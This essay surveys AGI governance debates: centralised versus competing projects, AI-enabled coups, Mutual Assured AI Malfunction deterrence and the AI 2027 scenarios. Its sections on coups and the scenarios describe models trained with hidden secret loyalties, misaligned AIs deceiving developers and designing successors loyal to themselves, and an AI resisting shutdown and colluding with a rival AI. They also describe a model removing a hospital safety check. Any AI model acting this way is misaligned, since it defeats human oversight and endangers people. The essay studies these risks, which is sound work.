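Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of centralising "very unclear" and guess that it is probably net bad because of the danger from concentrated power. Their firmest advice is that nobody should be confident a single project would be good. They think good design matters more than the number of projects, and they would rather improve both options than campaign for either.

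They also reject the common argument that a single project is inevitable and that its critics should therefore help design it. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training costs $100 billion and brings in $250 billion, two companies that split the revenue would each take in $125 billion, enough to cover their costs. To stop a leader from pulling away during an intelligence explosion, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

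The guess depends heavily on how China would respond to a merger. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to speed up enough that a merger would not make AI takeover much less likely. They acknowledge they might be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, and Anthropic's later figures for Chinese chip production make such a shortage more plausible. In that case, a merger might lengthen the lead.

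### How a leader could seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues explain how the head of an AI project, or of a government, could take over a country. An army of robots that obeyed one person would replace the soldiers who might refuse to take part. The leader might not need formal command of the army, because developers can train a model to hide its real aims. A chief executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next models, which would pass it on to their successors. The leader would also have exclusive use of the best models for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

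In the report's fictional example, the American government merges all frontier development in 2030 under Nathan Reeves. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and he has these systems make every later model secretly loyal to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside tester can find the secret loyalty. The armed forces then adopt drones and tanks that run on these models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state.

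A rival with comparable models would have had a better chance of catching Reeves, and the army could have bought some of its robots elsewhere. But Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that rivalry could also help him, because a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would expose a secret loyalty.

Reeves starts with broad authority and gradually becomes a dictator. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who compares a single AGI project to the One Ring in Tolkien's novels, gives a reason to expect this. Most people want some good things and some selfish ones, and they behave well partly because others reward them for it. Someone with enough power no longer needs those rewards, and subordinates stop passing on criticism. Cotton-Barratt also thinks even a benevolent leader would wrong everyone else by making them live at the leader's mercy. He would worry less about three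 projects than one, because each would have customers to satisfy and rivals able to punish it, provided the three didn't collude.

This is a good reason to want checks on a leader, but it doesn't show how likely a coup is. The report doesn't give a probability either, although Davidson considers the threat about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected.

### If nobody controls the AI

Reeves succeeds only because his AI systems obey him. One commenter argued that Forethought's verdict depends entirely on a low probability of AI takeover, since a leader can't abuse power that the AI has taken. Hadshar and Davidson had put the danger from misalignment below 10 percent, without modelling how it compared with the danger from concentrated power. If takeover is likely, the commenter reasoned, the first project's caution matters, rather than the number of projects close behind it. The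 commenter preferred rule by almost any group of humans to a permanent loss of human control, though without wanting the Pentagon or a company to rule forever.

*The Hopium Wars*, an essay attacking what it calls the "AGI entente delusion", argues that developers will probably build AGI before anyone has solved the problem of controlling it. It says that building thinking machines has turned out to be easier than replicating the human brain, much as flying machines were easier to build than mechanical birds, but that controlling AI has proved harder than many researchers expected. If that is right, the United States would not control AGI even if it built it before China.

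Forethought gave the commenter two answers. The first was that a human dictatorship isn't obviously better than an AI one, and that some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The second, which seems stronger, was that even a high chance of AI takeover would not show that centralising is good, because a merger might intensify the race with China and so make takeover even more likely. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a high risk settles the question, but it depends on the forecast about China, which Hadshar and Davidson are unsure of.

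The same problem came up in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and ends the race that makes an AI takeover likely, a coup could be the lesser evil. One commenter replied that people plotting a coup would have to hand great power to their AI systems while most other humans opposed them, which would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take over instead. Another noted that a coup in one country wouldn't necessarily stop an international race. Davidson agreed that preventing coups could in principle make an AI takeover more likely, but didn't think it usually would. Checking models for hidden aims, protecting their weights and monitoring what they do should help against both dangers.

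### One careless laboratory or one careful one

Another commenter said Forethought had left out the argument that building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The commenter thought attack is easier than defence, since people die easily and a few successful threats might be enough to gain control. An aligned system built three months earlier would then offer little protection against a misaligned one. The commenter preferred to draw once, inspect the result and use it to improve the odds before drawing again.

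Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that she worries more about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that "one good apple" might save the bunch, because a single responsible company could share a solution to alignment, prove by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or show that a safe way of working can also make money. Other companies would then have no excuse for being less careful. He thought that five projects, two of which had solved alignment, would probably be safer than one project with a two in five chance of solving it.

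The commenter gave these achievements a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of changing the risk much if they happened, but doubted that a company would hand a valuable discovery to its competitors. Davidson replied that a company could instead use an aligned AI to test other companies' AIs. He also said that at present one careful laboratory does more good than one careless laboratory does harm, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

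Davidson's reversal means that the best number of projects might fall as AI improves, and that a company has only a limited time to set a good example. Some later evidence has gone against him. The commenter observed that after several companies released models that plainly lied to users, customers, including the commenter, switched to those models anyway because they were more capable. Davidson said this changed his view slightly, and other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

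### Who is supposed to lead

A single leader could be a company, a government or a group of governments, and the reasons for trusting each differ. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rests mainly on the failings of private companies, which are not evidence that the US government would do better. One commenter on Forethought's note abandoned a draft of a similar post because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from Kokotajlo's team, a small committee of officials and company leaders has control.

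*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* would leave development to one or more companies, with shareholders around the world, stronger corporate governance and government rules. It presents this as imperfect but practical, especially if AGI is close, since the companies already exist. Forethought objects that corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI obeyed him. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of any society.

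Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) prefers a coalition of democracies. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

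The plan doesn't rely on American goodwill alone. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down any of the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and nobody could run the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock it.

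Forethought gives two reasons to trust such a coalition. First, its members would fear one another and so insist on checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want it than a leader chosen at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than one in 1,000. But this protects only decisions in which the other leaders have a say. One leader has a majority on all other decisions, so the risk there is still 10 percent.

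A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. Forethought thinks it would be less feasible, since the United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and more prone to concessions to authoritarian governments and deadlock in the Security Council. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people said that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a democratic project. The survey shows that the choice of members matters, but it measures citizens' views, not how governments with superintelligence would behave.

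The plan's historical model is Intelsat, an international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic value. Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control, but a communications satellite could never have helped one member overpower the rest.

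Hadshar and Davidson had judged a Western monopoly probably bad. The 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international monopoly because it gives more weight to having time to slow down during an intelligence explosion, even if only for a few months at a time, and because the project would give other countries a veto over the most important decisions. It lists abuse of power among the project's main disadvantages compared with well-regulated companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as unfinished work that the organisation doesn't currently plan to continue.

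### What insiders and critics said in 2026

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September offered some evidence of how the companies now in the lead behave. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly", as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

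In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. The signatories agreed that Anthropic was untrustworthy, but they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about whom to trust instead.

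That same month, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

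The employees were also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would give a few executives the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about, so a company trying to be careful could create the conditions for a coup.

The statement and the resignation are evidence that competition can lead people who understand the danger to take risks anyway. That supports having fewer competitors as much as it supports distrusting the leader. Neither shows that anyone at these companies wants to seize power. Axios reported that the unreleased models had also been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If so, the companies' own staff have reason to worry about the AI as well as about their employers.

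### Abuse of power against loss of control

Whether a single project is safer depends mainly on how likely its leader is to abuse power compared with how likely the AI is to escape everyone's control. Suppose that, if AI stays under human control, the chance that somebody seizes power is 5 percent with several projects and 15 percent with one. Suppose also that a seizure of power and an AI takeover are equally bad. The table gives the total chance of either disaster, first if merging the projects cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth, and then if it raises that risk by a tenth because China races harder.

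| Risk of AI takeover with several projects | Several projects | One project, takeover risk cut by a fifth | One project, takeover risk raised by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 14.5 percent | 21.8 percent | 24.4 percent |
| 60 percent | 62.0 percent | 55.8 percent | 71.1 percent |

If a merger cuts takeover risk by a fifth, a single project is safer only when that risk would otherwise be above about 37 percent. Someone as worried as Kokotajlo, who thinks takeover more likely than not under current conditions, would therefore have a reason to centralise. At Forethought's lower level of concern about misalignment, several projects would still be safer. If a merger makes takeover more likely, several projects are safer at both levels of concern.

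The 37 percent threshold also depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If rule by a small group is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the threshold falls to about 5 percent, and even a reader who accepts Forethought's estimate of misalignment risk might favour a single project. Davidson has argued that a single person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so, which would raise the threshold.

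## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: preventing any single winner by threat

National-lead strategies and plans for a single Western project both require others to trust whoever leads. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that rival states will refuse. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to threaten to sabotage each other's attempts at superintelligence, and think this threat could stop either country from winning outright. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

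### Why a rival would interfere

An American project that might produce superintelligence within a year would alarm the Chinese government whether or not the Americans could control the AI. If they kept control, they might use it to develop weapons that China couldn't match, perhaps including some that disable its nuclear forces. If they lost control, the AI would threaten China along with everyone else. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project however careful or well-meaning the Americans were, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If each government expected the other to interfere, neither would gain much by rushing.

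Interference also looks feasible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. The paper considers this the most likely way for one country to leap ahead, and also a likely way to lose control, because AI systems would be designing their successors with minimal supervision. A threat that prevented it would therefore reduce the risks of both misalignment and conquest.

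The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, from spying and covert interference, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to hostilities that go beyond AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the target a chance to back down. Under the strategy, governments would keep the arrangement stable by discussing which activities would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and developing inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a commercial one. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a bid for dominance.

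### Parity among great powers, restriction for everyone else

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy". The United States and China would hold comparable AI systems, rather than AI being concentrated in one country or spread widely, and each would keep investing so as not to fall behind. To stop terrorists and other dangerous groups from using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, the plan relies on nonproliferation, including tight control of advanced chips.

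This scheme fits some states badly, because parity between two countries does not reassure a third. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Russia, which has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Nonproliferation requires companies to guard their models well, but deterrence requires rival governments to see what the companies are doing. Moderate security might keep out a terrorist group and still let in a national intelligence service. However, Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spying to monitor a project is hard to separate from spying to copy it.

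### What takes the place of trust

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leader uses its lead for safety and then treats the losers fairly. A leader could try to convince its rivals that it would do both. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game between two states, one of which may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader signals that it would respect its rival's sovereignty. The rival then decides whether to attack first, and if it doesn't, the leader decides whether to exploit its advantage.

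A state planning to dominate would also want to signal restraint, so the signal is convincing only if sending it would disadvantage such a state more than a restrained one. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule forbidding its models to help overthrow foreign governments. But he finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a country once nobody else could punish it for breaking its word.

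Under MAIM, China wouldn't need to believe the promise, because it could stop the project. Each government would still have to trust the other to read intelligence reports sensibly and to stop attacking a project that had slowed down. The threat also protects states only from each other, and would do little to prevent the head of a national project from seizing power at home with AI well short of superintelligence.

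### Five conditions for deterrence

For the threat to work, five things have to be true:

- Each side can see a dangerous project in time.
- Both sides recognise roughly the same threshold for a response.
- An attack can disable the project's facilities.
- The damage takes a long time to repair.
- The attack does not lead to a major war.

A government can count chips and data centres, but Arnold argues that new algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might also mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order an attack.

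False alarms could be common even if intelligence gathering were good. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts correctly classify 90 percent of the real bids and 90 percent of the harmless projects. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false, because harmless projects far outnumber real bids.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had already called this argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a successful threat to get them. States could begin with ordinary espionage, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest,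 and add inspections later, but the threat would then be least reliable at the start, when neither side had any practice in reading the other's intentions.

MIRI considers the lack of clear red lines the main flaw in MAIM. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

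The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but no single event marks when AI starts doing most of a company's research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

Critics doubt that a country could disable a rival's AI project and keep it disabled. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. MIRI doubts that lesser attacks would achieve much. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only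 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's projects, but MIRI's analyst had not seen this halt development.

These examples suggest that sabotage delays projects but doesn't end them. A delay could still be useful, since mutual sabotage would slow both countries and give alignment researchers more time. But if one country is much better at sabotage than the other, it gains a lead, which is what the threat was meant to prevent.

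*Avoiding war.* The RAND commentary warned that each side would scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official plan.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation and is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. That comparison isn't reassuring, because the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not.

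They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. The threat of losing a project may work this way, but anonymous sabotage conflicts with their hope that early attacks will show where the red lines are, because a government that can't tell who attacked it doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

Their better reply is that superintelligence would bring a risk of war anyway, so critics should compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race, not with peace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race makes war more likely. Each side may misjudge the balance of power, since AI is much harder to count than missiles, and a state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent, even without good reason, could be quick to attack in a crisis. But a government that adopts MAIM also prepares attack plans and leaves its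 own data centres exposed, and an uncontrolled race might not carry those dangers.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, points out a related problem. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The first response to a dangerous project could then be an act of open war.

### Is the prize too large to deter?

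The RAND commentary also objected that the threat of attack may not give a state a reason to abandon its project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack. If the two losses are about equal, the state might as well try to complete the project.

If superintelligence offers an enormous payoff, even a small chance of getting it can outweigh the risk of sabotage. One critic calls a version of this problem the "Jackpot Jinx". For example, if a successful project is worth 100 times what a sabotaged one costs, a state that simply weighs gains against losses will try whenever its chance of success is more than one in 101. To deter it, sabotage would have to work over 99 percent of the time. The critic treats the payoff as potentially infinite, in which case only sabotage that is certain to work would be enough.

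*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the scale of a possible disaster restrained nuclear powers but may not restrain countries racing to AGI. In its nuclear model, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of launching the strike, π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. With I at 10, D at 1,000 and an even chance of success, the prize has to be worth 1,020. If the chance of success is only one in ten, it has to be worth 9,100. Greater potential damage raises the bar further.

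In the paper's model of the AGI race, D does not affect a country's decision to continue or wait. Waiting does not make catastrophe any less likely, because the rival carries on, so a country has no reason to hold back however bad the catastrophe might be. If a country could stop its rival through sabotage, waiting would make it safer, and the expected damage would affect its decision.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If the threats were aimed at the most dangerous methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, other states would know what it intended. MIRI adds that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if the gamble looked good in theory.

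The jackpot argument also depends on the winner being able to control the superintelligence it builds. If the superintelligence has an even chance of escaping control, and losing control would be as bad as keeping it would be good, then building it has an expected value of zero even without sabotage. Deterrence is therefore easier when governments take misalignment seriously, and hardest when leaders are confident that the AI will obey them. Those leaders are also the most likely to be careless about safety.

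### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast of what states will do and advice about what they should do. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to become the default and urged the United States to prepare for it. The advice could be wrong even if the forecast is right, since states might sabotage each other in ways that make everyone less safe.

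Delaney tests the forecast by dividing it into three steps, using the example of an American lead:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70 percent |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60 percent |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 percent |

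Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 percent. Someone who put each step at 80 percent would still get only about 50 percent. However, the second step requires actual attacks, so the estimate partly leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat alone makes the United States slow down.

The first step is uncertain. In an earlier essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that automated research could turn a small gap into a huge one. Delaney also notes that a nuclear deterrent may survive even a superintelligent opponent, and that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no sign so far that China is determined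 to race.

Whether states should build on MAIM depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares a confrontation that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a joint slowdown, and the United States racing alone without Chinese interference. Suppose that alignment would succeed 50 percent of the time in the American race and 80 percent of the time after a joint slowdown. Suppose also that a confrontation leads either to the slowdown or to war, and that war would be a total loss. If an American future and a shared one are equally good, the confrontation has the better expected outcome when the chance of war is below 37.5 percent. If alignment would succeed 75 percent of the time even in the race, that limit falls to about 6 percent.

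Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM should want remote data centres with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, while anyone who prefers an American race should want protected data centres, training spread across many sites and a credible promise of severe retaliation. Research on verification and alignment is useful in both cases.

### Surviving the transition instead

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that would protect AI projects. In an early 2026 essay, Mazarr recommends what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and each would watch the other closely and keep up with its progress. Above all, they would make their AI industries and the rest of society harder to damage.

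His proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances that take years to turn into military power. Neither country would then have a reason to attack at any particular moment, though he admitted that leaders might act on a fear of sudden defeat even if the fear were mistaken. He expected the nearer danger to be a series of separate incidents, including some in which AI systems caused harm on their own. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits that description.

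Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND. Their plan draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and prepare defences against weapons its rivals developed with the help of AI. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep options open however the technology develops, without winning the race or slowing it down.

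Resilience conflicts with MAIM, because if both countries protected their data centres well, neither could easily stop the other from starting an intelligence recursion. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy therefore suits someone who worries mainly about war and expects alignment to be manageable. It offers much less to someone who thinks a rushed project would probably lose control of its AI, because it does nothing to slow either country down.

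### The time and computing power a project needs

MAIM rests mainly on the assumption that a rival can detect and stop a project before it becomes decisive. For example, China might need three months to discover that an American company has fully automated its research, one month to agree on a response and two months to carry it out. If the company needed a year to reach superintelligence, China would have six months to spare. If the company needed only six weeks, it would reach superintelligence before China discovered that its research was automated.

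MIRI thinks a recursion might happen too quickly for rivals to detect and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if it proved faster. A very slow takeoff would also undermine MAIM, though less dangerously, because China could keep up by copying American advances and would have no need to attack. MAIM therefore suits a takeoff of moderate speed, which would alarm rivals but leave them time to act.

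Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also break down if the computing power needed for training fell. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. Running millions of automated researchers would still need large data centres, but companies already have those for their customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, not just where they were. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to help with such inspections eventually, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

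If rivals can't stop a project once it is under way, the case for using threats to keep countries level fails. A government that fears losing then has a reason to attack much earlier, on weaker evidence, or to race for the lead. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at making advanced chips and building very large data centres, which other countries can see years before anyone has a superintelligence. That would leave more time to respond, but it would also prevent much of the useful AI that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to keep.

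## AI 2027 and its version with several competing companies

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a race between the United States and China so close that American leaders must decide whether to keep using an AI that their own researchers believe is working against them. The two countries sabotage each other's AI projects but only slow them down. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They meant it as a forecast, and they don't endorse many of the decisions in it.

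### What the authors assume

In AI 2027, one American company, OpenBrain, leads. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and in mid-2026 the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and by August China is only two months behind, although OpenBrain alone has twice as much computing power as all of China.

AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff, in which AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows in December. It gets these dates by estimating how long people would need for each step without AI's help, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the research. If people would need three years for a step and AI made them five times as fast, the step would take about seven months. The whole process takes about a year in the story, but AI 2027 says it could plausibly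 go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

In AI 2027, alignment fails by default. OpenBrain mostly trains its models to succeed at difficult tasks, and outside a few areas where it can check the answers, it can't tell whether a model is honest or only appears to be. The models end up valuing whatever earned high scores. OpenBrain has only about ten experienced specialists working on alignment.

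This third assumption has much less support than the second. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that the team had no quantitative model of alignment like its model of takeoff. He said that most of the authors simply expected misalignment when they began, and that he was confused about how likely alignment is to go well. He thought the team had given a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the specific goals it chose for the misaligned AI.

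### A vote with two outcomes

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. After their memo leaks to the press, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, even though DeepCent is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project wrote one ending for each decision, and in both the vote is six to four.

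In the first ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The new model gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it. By November the American lead has grown to three months, and China, alarmed by its own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning. Both countries then let their AI systems build robot factories and weapons at enormous speed. In 2029 the two superintelligences negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor to uphold it. Both are misaligned, and the successor, which serves only them, kills almost everyone in 2030.

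In this ending, rival countries build two superintelligences with somewhat different goals. The rivalry doesn't protect people, because the AI systems would lose more by fighting than by sharing power with each other. Human extinction is among the less certain parts of the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone below 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

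In the second ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a replacement that reasons in plain English, so that people can follow its thinking. This safer model speeds up AI research much less than Agent-4 did, making it 20 times as fast as people could manage alone rather than 70 times.

OpenBrain loses its lead, and the president restores it by effectively closing the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence that appears to be aligned and, in the story, is. The Chinese company, which could not risk slowing down, has built a misaligned one. The American AI makes a deal with its weaker rival, giving it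 a share of the resources in space.

In the story, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, comes to control the world's most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project calls this a takeover by the committee. The committee then uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world, though nothing compels it to.

People also need luck with the technology. Lifland said he and his coauthors tried to write a slowdown that would still succeed if alignment took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the politics believable.

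### Three companies a month apart

By the start of 2026, several American companies were close to the lead. That January, the AI Futures Project published another version of the story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, a research trainee whom Lifland and Kokotajlo advised. Veld deliberately changed two things. The American rivals NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

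The three companies rush to sell their models. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public is furious, Congress funds safety research, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris has built its business on reliability, so it keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than the others do. Its model Elara-3 turns out to be aligned.

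When the evidence against Agent-4 leaks, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The White House orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and transfers most of the company's computing power to Elaris, which uses a fifth of its total for alignment and control. But Agent-4 has already allied with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. Within weeks, Iran has attacked an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China are threatening nuclear war.

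The two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have most of the rest of the universe. China's AI receives 50 percent of space, Agent-4 receives 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages the last 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

Elara-3 agrees to give the weaker side three-quarters of space because a war would kill a great many people, and because it shares its owners' dislike of gambling. Suppose people consider a quarter of space 95 percent as good as all of it, since either is more than they could use for a very long time. Then a guaranteed quarter is better than a 90 percent chance of everything, even ignoring the deaths a war would cause. The misaligned AIs are more willing to gamble, which makes their threats believable.

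To enforce the deal, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months, until they can install chips that run only a new AI designed to uphold the treaty. Veld thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the story slightly too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises.

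| | *AI 2027*: racing on | *AI 2027*: slowing down | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest American rivals** | 3–9 months behind | 3–9 months behind | 1 month behind |
| **Response to the evidence** | Quick fixes | A slower, more readable replacement | Shutdown, and support for a rival's AI |
| **Is any leading AI aligned?** | No | Yes, the American one | Yes, the one from Elaris |
| **Who ends up in control** | Misaligned AI | A small American committee | The United States and its allies on Earth, with misaligned AI holding 75 percent of space |

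### Why the comparison doesn't isolate polarity

Veld's scenario ends much better for people than extinction, but only partly because it has several competing companies. He also made alignment slightly easier, because he is more optimistic about it than the rest of the team, and had the American government respond more competently. Either change would improve the outcome of almost any AI scenario. But he made AI more persuasive too, which mostly helps the misaligned systems.

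Resistance to shutdown makes the world more dangerous, so it partly offsets the helpful changes. Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 gives up without a fight. If Agent-4 had fought, OpenBrain would have had no aligned AI to use against it for another two or three months, while in Veld's version Elaris already has an aligned AI that it could use.

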